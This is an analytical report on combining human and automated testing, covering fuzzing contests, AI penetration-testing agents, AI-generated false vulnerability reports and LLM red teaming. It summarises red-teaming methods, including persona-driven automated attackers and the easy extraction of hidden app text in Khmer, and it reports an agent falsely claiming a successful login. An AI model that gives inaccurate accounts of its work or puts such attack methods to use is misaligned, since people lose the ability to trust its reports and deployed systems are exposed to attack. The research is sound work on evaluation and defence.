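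The contest's tools kept finding bugs in real software after the final. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, now credits the contest with 27 confirmed bugs in real projects, including the data-transfer tool cURL. One of the tools, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 more across 26 projects. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos drew much more attention for finding serious vulnerabilities, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the contest's open-source tools could do similar work at far lower cost.

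These totals don't separate severe bugs from minor ones. A project's maintainers are usually best placed to do that, since they know who uses the faulty code and what an attacker could reach through it. If a model found a severe bug in software that fuzzers had tested for years, the result would be particularly informative, because it would show that a model can find important bugs that extensive fuzzing missed.

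So people may be losing the job of getting a stalled search moving again, but they still have to check, rank and fix the bugs it finds, and they have more of this work when the search finds bugs faster.

### When nothing crashes

A language model doesn't crash when it gives dangerous advice. For AI agents, developers can often write a substitute for the crash, such as a program that checks whether the agent sent private data to an outsider. Fuzzing is a fairly good guide to red teaming in such cases, but a weaker one when the failure is harmful text, because a grader has to judge the text and may be wrong. The Good-Turing estimate covers only failures that the test can detect, so a low estimate based on a poor grader's judgments offers little reassurance.

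Code coverage doesn't carry over well to language models either. Aschermann and colleagues point out that it reveals very little about encryption code written without branches, since every input runs the same instructions, and language models have much the same problem. An automated attacker needs some other measure of progress, and people may have to supply it. *Rainbow Teaming* used a grid of risks and attack styles as its measure, and adding a row or column to that grid is rather like writing an IJON annotation.

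HaCRS also suggests that red teams may be discarding useful material. Its workers' inputs almost never caused a crash, yet they led the fuzzer to crashes in 20 more programs. Red teamers usually hand over only the attacks that succeeded, but their failed attempts might also make good seeds, especially if they led the model into an unusual situation. Hints can compete for a limited number of attempts, so a developer could give each human idea its own small budget of attempts and leave the main search alone, as IJON does with its temporary fuzzer.

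To use the switching rule on an AI system, someone first has to decide which failures count as the same. Suppose each attack costs 5 cents, and 1,000 of 100,000 attacks succeed. If every new wording counts as a new failure, all 1,000 have appeared exactly once, so the next new failure should cost $5 to find, and under the rule the developer would keep the machine running. If a judge sorts the same successes into 10 kinds, and 2 have appeared only once, the next new kind should cost $2,500 to find, and the developer should already have called in a person.

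## People and AI agents in penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a live system, such as a company's network, whereas a fuzzer usually attacks one program, often on a copy that can crash without harm. The owner first sets out which machines the testers may attack and what they must not do. The testers then map the network, look for weak points and try to exploit them, sometimes using one machine to reach the next. Finally, they report the flaws, ranked by severity, so that the owner can repair the worst first. Most tests take one or two weeks.

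### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack a large university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work over four days.

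The most successful agent was ARTEMIS, which the researchers built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model plans the attack and assigns tasks to other agents, which can work in parallel. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours.

Each valid flaw earned points for severity, from 8 for a critical flaw through 5, 3 and 2 down to 1 for a merely informational one. It also earned points for complexity. If $d$ is how hard the flaw was to detect and $e$ is how hard it was to exploit, the complexity score was

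$$\begin{cases} d+e & \text{if the tester exploited the flaw,}\\ d-0.2e & \text{if the tester only confirmed it.}\end{cases}$$

A flaw with $d=2$ and $e=5$ was therefore worth 7 complexity points with a working exploit and 1 without.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Severity score | Complexity score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional with the highest total | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
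| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional with the highest severity score | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 34.3 | 26.9 | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex (a general coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, and it would also have come second on severity alone. But the professional in first place would have been a different person, who mostly reported out-of-date software with known weaknesses and apparently confirmed most of these flaws without exploiting them. A university that wanted to close its most dangerous holes would probably have found that person's report more useful than the overall winner's. (The severity weights in the published list of findings add up to 72 for this person, not 64, which would strengthen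 the point.)

ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, but the ten together found 49 distinct flaws, while the better of its two versions found 9. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The two versions also found mostly different flaws. On a network this large, another tester, human or AI, will probably find something new.

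The conditions were easier than in a real attack, because the IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models are also old now. Lin and colleagues designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing its approach with one professional's. If the ranked runs used that version, the test did not purely compare people with a machine, because a person's work had informed the machine's design.

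### What each side missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a browser-based remote-control tool. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical interfaces, found minor faults in the same tool, reported them and moved on. It did better on an older server whose management page would not open in modern browsers. The people who tried gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

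ARTEMIS and the professionals also followed up leads differently. When ARTEMIS found a promising lead, it immediately sent an agent to investigate. One professional noted a vulnerable directory server early and never went back to it. But after finding a flaw, the best professionals were more likely to investigate further, while ARTEMIS tended to report it at once and look elsewhere.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether people could steer ARTEMIS by giving it hints at the start. They chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, the vaguest of which named only the machine. It had one two-hour trial for each flaw at each level. It found the flaw in 7 of 12 trials with the three more detailed levels and in 1 of 8 trials with the two vaguest. It found every flaw at least once, so it seems to have missed them earlier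 more because it didn't know what to look for than because it lacked the skill to exploit them. Luck also mattered, since it missed the remote-control flaw with the most detailed hint but found it when told only which machine to attack.

This is some of the most direct evidence that human direction helps an automated attacker find particular flaws. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, and rediscovering a flaw that a person has found doesn't increase the total number of flaws found. In the earlier notation, it enlarges $A_H$ but not $H \cup A_H$. Hints would be more useful if they covered suspicions that nobody had time to pursue, like the forgotten directory server. It may therefore be better to give an agent a human tester's list of unfinished leads than the finished report.

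### Steering, stepping in and checking

Competitions make it easier to see when people intervene, but their results are an imperfect guide to performance on live networks. ARTEMIS did about as well as a simpler agent using the same model on a standard set of competition puzzles (48.6% against 45.9%), but its severity score on the university network was more than twice the simpler agent's.

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant. They were supposed to direct it throughout, and most had expected to work by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole puzzle and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, competitors typically returned the output within 23 seconds, and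 they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Often the AI directed the work while the person passed commands and output between it and the computer.

PentestGPT, an older assistant, was designed to divide the work in a similar way. According to *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), the model supplied the expertise while people ran the commands, checked the results and corrected the strategy. PentestGPT placed 24th of 248 teams in a competition.

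Steering the assistant worked better when people had something to add, and the strongest competitors told it what they had noticed and which explanations they were considering. Competitors with more experience using AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for the less experienced. But the experienced users may also have known more about security, so better instructions probably explain only part of the gap.

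Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the same puzzles without human help. The best one scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Its developers then returned to the five puzzles it had failed and stepped in when it got stuck. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and would have won the contest.

On one of those puzzles, the agent kept trying to run a program that needed a screen, which its computer didn't have. A person told it to study the code instead, gave it a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program. The agent did the rest of the work. Some of the person's help was insight, and some only made up for the limitations of the agent's computer.

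This is close to a comparison of two ways to divide the work. Students who took the lead and used AI for help mostly scored below the agent working alone, while an agent that took the lead and got occasional human help beat everyone. The order alone shouldn't get credit for this result, because the helpers were the agent's own developers, knew which puzzles it had failed, and had extra time after the contest. Nobody reported giving the agent the same extra time on those five puzzles without human help, so some of the gain could have come from trying again.

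*The Role of AI in Modern Penetration Testing* (2025), a review, describes a more literal kind of human-first testing, in which a system watches human testers and automates their repetitive tasks in later tests. This should save time, but the system is unlikely to find kinds of flaws that those testers would have missed.

### What false reports cost

In the university test, people also checked the results at the end. The researchers rejected two of the professionals' 71 reports and seven of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS, including one duplicate from each group. In one case, ARTEMIS tried a default password, received a response that normally means success, and reported that it had logged in, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

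ARTEMIS made these mistakes even though it had a triage module. The module checks that a report describes a plausible flaw, is within the agreed limits and doesn't repeat an earlier report. It then tries to reproduce the flaw, and assigns a severity and writes the final report only if it succeeds. Three of the six false reports that got through were rated high or critical, so an owner reading the reports in order of severity would have reached them early.

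The researchers also corrected the severity ratings of more than 20 of the professionals' valid findings, usually upwards. One professional gave the lowest possible rating to an open directory that exposed 27,000 users, and the researchers raised it to critical.

The time it takes to check reports can change which tester is cheapest. Lin and colleagues put the cost of the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS at about $18 an hour, but the version that came second cost $59. A penetration tester on the average American salary costs about $60. Suppose that someone at $60 an hour spends two hours checking each report, whether it is true or false. (The two hours is an invented figure, and the sums leave out the researcher who watched the agents throughout.)

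| Tester | Ten hours of searching | Checking the reports | Total per valid flaw | Total per severity point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average professional | $600 | $852 | $210 | $42 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $590 | $1,320 | $212 | $35 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | $182 | $1,320 | $250 | $52 |

The version that was cheapest to run becomes the most expensive because nearly half of its reports were invalid. The mixed-model version costs about as much as a person for each valid flaw, but less per severity point, because more of the flaws it found were critical. In every row, checking reports costs more than searching for flaws.

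If checking took only half an hour, the cost per valid flaw would fall to about $118 for the professional, $102 for the mixed-model version and $85 for the GPT-5 version, so the cheap GPT-5 agent would be the best value. Anyone deciding when to switch from a machine to a person should therefore count checking as part of the machine's cost.

### The flood of reports at cURL

Open-source maintainers have faced much worse rates. cURL, the data-transfer tool, paid bounties for security flaws until the end of January 2026. By then, fewer than 5% of the reports it received described confirmed vulnerabilities (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Copilot or Culprit?*). Near the end, seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours (ITPro, *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*). In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, cURL's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, described long, elaborate AI-written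 reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist, some of which named functions that weren't in the program. A maintainer had to check each report by hand.

If each report takes $t$ hours to check and a share $v$ of them is genuine, the maintainers spend

$$\frac{t}{v}$$

hours for each genuine flaw. At two hours a report, a 5% share means 40 hours, a full working week. ARTEMIS's better version, with nine valid reports out of eleven, would need about 2.4 hours.

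cURL stopped paying and, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, moved its reports to GitHub. HackerOne and Google also suspended some of their reporting channels. By April 2026 about 16% of cURL's reports were genuine, which would cut the time to 12.5 hours per flaw. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models were also improving, and the figures can't separate the two effects. By October, Stenberg was describing the problem as "high volume, high quality", because maintainers now had many genuine flaws to fix.

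### What proof of exploitability changes

A polished report used to be a reasonable sign of careful work, but now anyone can generate one. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is now telling whether a well-written report describes a real flaw. A proof of concept that the recipient can run is much better evidence of a flaw than good writing.

The study by Liu and colleagues supports this. They examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Language models classified the reports, and people checked the disagreements. The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce the bug. AI help with writing the report made no such difference. Careful reporters may be more likely to reproduce bugs, so this doesn't prove that doing so makes a report more reliable. But some reporters would also drop a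 false report after failing to reproduce the bug.

The proof can be wrong, so the receiver has to run it independently and check that it shows what the report claims. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (steps or programs meant to trigger the bug again), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers.

Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered, after checking the claims and making sure the bugs were reproducible. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not settled the rest. These reporters were unusually careful and chose what to submit, so others may not do as well. Still, the result suggests that maintainers' trouble with AI-written reports comes largely from senders not doing these checks before submitting.

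Maintainers can fail to act on a report even when the bug is real. In the larger dataset, they took more actions on AI-assisted reports of bugs that people had discovered than on reports of bugs that AI had discovered. They may have trusted reports of AI discoveries less, or those reports may have needed less follow-up.

A strict demand for proof would also exclude some serious flaws. Testers can't safely demonstrate every flaw on a live network. Lin and colleagues told participants not to delete data or shut down services, but to document whether such attacks were feasible. Other flaws are too complex for any automatic test to confirm. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Project Glasswing, which gave software firms access to a frontier AI model, and found that disclosures of these complex flaws rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a machine could verify.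 Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their previous level.

So it makes sense for people to read the reports with a working proof first, without discarding the rest. Reports with a proof can go straight to someone who judges severity and plans the repair. The others need an expert to read them, and the expert has more time for this if the developer has spared them 40-hour searches for a single flaw.

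### What stronger agents leave for people to do first

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help or a planted way in.

If an agent can do this, there is much less reason to have a person search a network first for ordinary ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. That cost is less than a tester on the average salary earns in an hour, and much less than the cost of ten hours with the better version of ARTEMIS.

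But a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. An attacker on a real network may have to avoid notice, and the evidence that models are improving at this is weaker. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of Irregular's evasion challenges, compared with 51% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. If a test is meant to show whether the defenders notice an intruder, an experienced person may still be the better choice to go first.

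People also have to decide what the test is for. An agent can find a route to a machine without knowing whether the machine runs a hospital's appointments or holds only old lecture notes. The severity of the flaw depends on that difference, which the owner knows. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result. People can use those assessments to tell an agent which systems to concentrate on and which to leave alone. The assessments can also make triage faster, because a reviewer who already knows what each machine does can rank a finding without investigating the machine first.

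## How the choice of human testers changes what is found

The owner of a network knows which machines matter most, but the people best able to recognise a stereotype or bad medical advice may not work for the AI developer. Who the human testers are therefore partly determines what they add to automation, whether they search first or last.

Testers can differ in how they attack, which changes what a model produces, and in how they judge, which changes what they report. Studies in which people rate their own attacks can't separate these two effects. Suppose one group draws harmful responses in 50% of attempts and recognises 80% of those responses as harmful, while a second group draws them in 80% of attempts and recognises 50%. Both groups would report a 40% success rate, even though the second is better at attacking and worse at judging.

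### Members of a group and outsiders

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) measured attacking and judging separately. They had 225 people in the United States hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model in January 2024. A program wrote each tester's instructions by combining a rule for the model to break, a level of aggression and a type of use. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group to target.

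The plan was for members of the targeted group to carry out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half. The researchers then had 286 people, most of whom had also attacked the model, judge conversations they had not seen before. The last column of the table gives the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance if members and outsiders did not really differ.

| Measure | Group members | Outsiders | Probability by chance |
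|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Judged to break the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Judged to break the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Judged to break a rule, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Weidinger and colleagues found a significant difference between judges but not between attackers. The attacker's background may still matter. Members of the targeted group broke some rule six percentage points more often than outsiders did. This gap was as large as the overall gap between judges, but less certain. The instructions also told every attacker which rule and group to target, which limited how much personal experience could matter. Members and outsiders could also find different flaws while succeeding equally often.

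The judging result has problems too. Only 17% of the conversations were judged by both members and outsiders, so part of the gap may come from differences between the conversations. The outsiders' overall rate is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables. Even the tables' figures are lower than the outsiders' rate for each rule alone, which is odd for a combined rate.

The judges' reasons are more informative. Members objected more often to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model let a user's prejudice pass unchallenged and more readily accepted a disclaimer as a defence. A developer that adds members to its panel may therefore get more findings and different kinds of findings.

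STAR's four-point scale measured how sure a judge was that the model had broken a rule, which isn't quite the same as severity. But members of the targeted group were more likely to choose "definitely broke the rule", so if a developer ranked findings by these scores, the ranking would depend on who was on the panel.

When two judges disagreed by at least two points, a third read both explanations and gave a separate verdict. This can help with triage because it shows what the judges disagree about. Some disagreed about the harm itself, and others about the wording of the rule, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it. Judging took 1,622 hours, slightly more than the 1,614 hours of attacking, so automating every attack would have saved only about half of the human time.

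### Experts and ordinary raters

Researchers can isolate the effect of judging only if everyone judges the same conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had people of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds in the United States judge the same 350 conversations with an early chatbot. After the researchers removed careless raters, 104 remained. Safety experts at the company also judged each conversation.

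The experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the conversations. They rated 30% unsafe that the crowd rated safe, and 4% safe that the crowd rated unsafe. The crowd chose unsafe less often even though a single "yes" to any of 16 questions was enough for that rating. But the experts also wrote the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have differed because they knew the policy better, not because they were better at recognising harm. The researchers had also chosen the conversations to include many unsafe ones, so experts and crowds would probably disagree less often about ordinary use.

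A majority vote can also hide a large minority. Suppose 40% of people would call a certain response unsafe. A panel of 104 people drawn at random would nearly always vote it safe. A panel of three would vote it unsafe with probability

$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 \approx 0.35.$$

Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. If 40% of people would see a flaw in a response, and randomly chosen panels of three decide by majority vote, about a third of the panels would report the flaw and the rest would dismiss it. If the 40% come mostly from one community, the result depends heavily on whether anyone from that community is on the panel.

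There is less evidence on experts as attackers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares attacks assembled at random from a pool of techniques with attacks assembled under expert guidance. Guidance raised the success rate on every susceptible model. Across ten combinations of model and type of harm, random and guided attacks tended to do well on the same combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The paper interprets this as a sign that experts amplified weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

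That conclusion goes too far if it means that the experts found no new flaws, because two attackers can both do best against the same model in the same area and still find different flaws. The correlation does suggest that a developer could use a cheap random search to decide where to send its experts, which supports automation-first testing in areas where someone has already defined the harm.

### Language and culture

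In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised a test of cultural bias in models used across Asia. Fifty-four specialists from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models in person, and another 308 people took part online (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025).

The specialists met before the test to list the biases they expected, and each country chose its three main concerns. India's specialists added caste, and Vietnam's explained that age prejudice there tends to favour older people. During the test, the specialists posed as ordinary users and avoided obvious attacks.

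Some of the failures would be hard for an outsider to notice. One model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. Nothing in the dialogue was offensive on its face, but each prisoner's name and vice together fit an ethnic stereotype. In another case, a tester gave a model a false and insulting meaning for a Thai idiom, and the model repeated it. A judge who didn't know the idiom could easily have accepted the answer.

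| Language of the test | Responses submitted | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |

IMDA's suggestion that safeguards may work less well outside English is plausible, but the reported shares are of the responses that testers chose to submit, not of all their attempts. Also, IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English submissions, while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones. If the local annotators recognised more of the bias, the gap could have appeared even if the safeguards worked equally well in every language.

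The scoring also shaped what testers looked for. The organisers gave three points for a success in one prompt but only one point for a success in three, and 86.1% of the accepted failures took only one prompt.

The next challenge, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), largely removed the problem of different judges. Participants from 14 countries tried to extract hidden text from simulated apps, so success didn't depend on anyone's idea of harm. IMDA recruited more than 80 specialists in AI research, cybersecurity, linguistics and other fields.

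One participant needed about 65 minutes and 58 techniques to get data out of an app in English, but succeeded immediately in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. This is only one case, and a participant who tried English first would have had some practice before switching to Khmer. According to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, the full report also concluded that the weakness was greater in regional languages. A developer that tests only in English could miss easy attacks that a Khmer speaker without special hacking skills might find quickly.

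Microsoft began recruiting outside experts more widely in July 2026, when it announced its External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the alliance's two parts. Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents without requiring particular results, and it is building a network of specialists who can join its own tests. It wants regional experts for languages and cultures its staff don't know, and other specialists for technical fields and types of attack its staff don't know well.

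The gifts to the labs may be small. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that the University of Washington received $25,000. That would pay for the 3,236 hours STAR's participants worked at less than $8 an hour. Microsoft has not said whether its regional experts will help define the harms before a test or join after its staff have set the scope.

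### What a large crowd can miss

Developers could also seek variety by inviting as many people as possible. Park and colleagues report that more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several companies at DEF CON in August 2023. CSET describes the event as a search for one-off prompts that would draw unwanted responses from several models.

Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these conversations with samples from STAR, from Anthropic's crowdworkers, and from ordinary users' reports of a chatbot behaving badly. Software then sorted the conversations in all four samples into 20 topics.

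Two of the topics (advice and recommendations, and software and images) accounted for 1,380 of the 3,165 user complaints, or 44%, but only 100 of the 11,626 red teaming conversations, less than 1%. The DEF CON testers had concentrated on other things, including passwords, personal data and how the models were trained.

Some of this gap is reasonable, because users also complain about answers that are merely unhelpful, and STAR's testers could not upload files. The exercises also used different models and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the choice of testers. It does show that thousands of conversations can leave out the situations where users most often run into trouble.

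### Lived experience and the burden on testers

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) treated having suffered a prejudice as the relevant expertise. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many employers and acquaintances assume to be less capable. Each tester had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to express this prejudice.

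The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. They often based scenarios on their own lives. One drew on what he had heard about parents who refuse to hire tutors from regional universities. Participants also counted it as harmful when a chatbot presented discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by themselves, which an outsider might have considered practical advice.

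Because the participants judged their own attempts and no outsiders took part, the success rate doesn't show whether their experience made them better attackers. The study's evidence about the effects on the testers is firmer. Participants' distress rose by slightly more than one standard deviation of their individual changes, a large effect. They also became more conscious of the stigma and had a lower opinion of their group's standing. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly.

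The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because their reactions were worrying. One participant said that when a chatbot speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Failing could also hurt, because a participant whose attacks never worked still had to keep drawing on humiliating memories. Many still took pride in the work, and 14 wanted a longer session.

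These effects appeared even though Kim and colleagues had excluded seven applicants with possible signs of trauma, let participants stop at any time with full pay, and provided a rest break, a debriefing and counselling contacts. People who do this work every day with less support may fare worse. Weidinger and colleagues let people rest and opt out, and paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush.

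Automation could reduce this burden by generating the many variants of an attack that a person would otherwise have to invent. Someone still has to read the responses, but a developer could show each judge only a sample. Writing about a fictional person may also help. Deng and colleagues had 11 practitioners write personas for an automated attacker, and those who wrote about themselves were more reluctant to pursue harmful content. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

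### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

A developer might not need to recruit a Thai linguist or a graduate of a regional university if a language model can imitate one. Deng and colleagues tested a version of this idea on six models. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded and a measure of how little the attacks' wording overlapped.

| Persona given to the automated attacker | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
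|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts invented during the search | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users invented during the search | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Ordinary-user personas, unlike expert ones, had little effect on how often attacks succeeded, though the invented ordinary users produced the most varied wording. More varied wording may not mean new flaws, and every search started from the same set of up to 150 harmful requests. The personas mostly changed how the attacker asked, whereas the specialists in Singapore changed the list of harms.

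Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas could be stereotypical and fall well short of real experience. The distinctive wording in the mother persona's successful attacks included "homemade" and references to the Prohibition era. This probably reflects a model's idea of mothers more than what mothers worry about.

The researchers did not compare the personas with real people of the same backgrounds, so their results can't show that personas can replace people. There is also reason to expect that they often can't, because automated attackers may share the blind spots of the models they test, as Park and colleagues warn. In the persona experiments, GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged the results, and was one of the six targets. If a model doesn't detect that it has matched names to ethnic stereotypes, a persona running on the same model may not detect it either.

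But a model may reproduce a prejudice well even if it doesn't classify it as harmful. In the Korean study, chatbots imitated the contempt that participants had met in real life, and in 17 cases added prejudices that the participant had not mentioned. Such a model might also write realistic attacks when playing someone who faces that contempt. So personas may be better substitutes for varied attackers than for varied judges. To test this, researchers could give real and simulated members of a group the same target and number of attempts, then have other real members judge the results without knowing who produced them.

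### Which people have to come before automation

The evidence on who should judge suggests that people should decide what counts as harm before automation begins, because the automated attacker and its grader both need that definition. People can judge the results afterwards. This is an inference, since none of these studies varied the order.

Singapore's workshops provide the best support for this. The organisers started from a widely used bias benchmark written for English speakers in the United States. Its nine categories don't include caste or regional origin within a country, yet five of the nine participating countries put regional origin among their three main concerns. An automated search limited to the benchmark's categories would probably have missed regional prejudice. IMDA plans to build automated tests from the workshop results, which makes this a human-first process.

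A definition of harm can also leave out kinds of failure. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red teaming inherited from military and computer security the idea that harm comes from hostile attackers. This draws attention away from harms in ordinary use, such as a model that reinforces stereotypes or handles some dialects badly. Automated graders can repeat these omissions. Wan and colleagues found that researchers often take their criteria from an earlier dataset or classifier without stating them. In one comparison, they also found that the choice of grader changed which model looked more robust.

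Judges who come after automation need to see more than the successes it reports. Suppose an automated attacker collects 10,000 responses and its grader flags 500. If 1% of the other 9,500 contain a harm that only certain people would recognise, 95 harmful responses never reach a human judge. A random sample of 300 unflagged responses would contain about three of them and would miss them all only about 5% of the time, since

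$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

Reading the sample at STAR's rate of judging would take about 58 hours. That is a lot of time, but recognising a single case of harm can give the developer a new category for automation to search. Human and automated work then alternate, and people change the definition of harm after they see some results.

A developer could test the inference by running the same automated attacker twice with the same budget, once with categories written by its own staff and once after outside experts had added to them. One panel, including members of the affected groups, would judge both sets of responses without knowing which was which. With separate panels, a difference between judges could be mistaken for a benefit of consulting the experts first.
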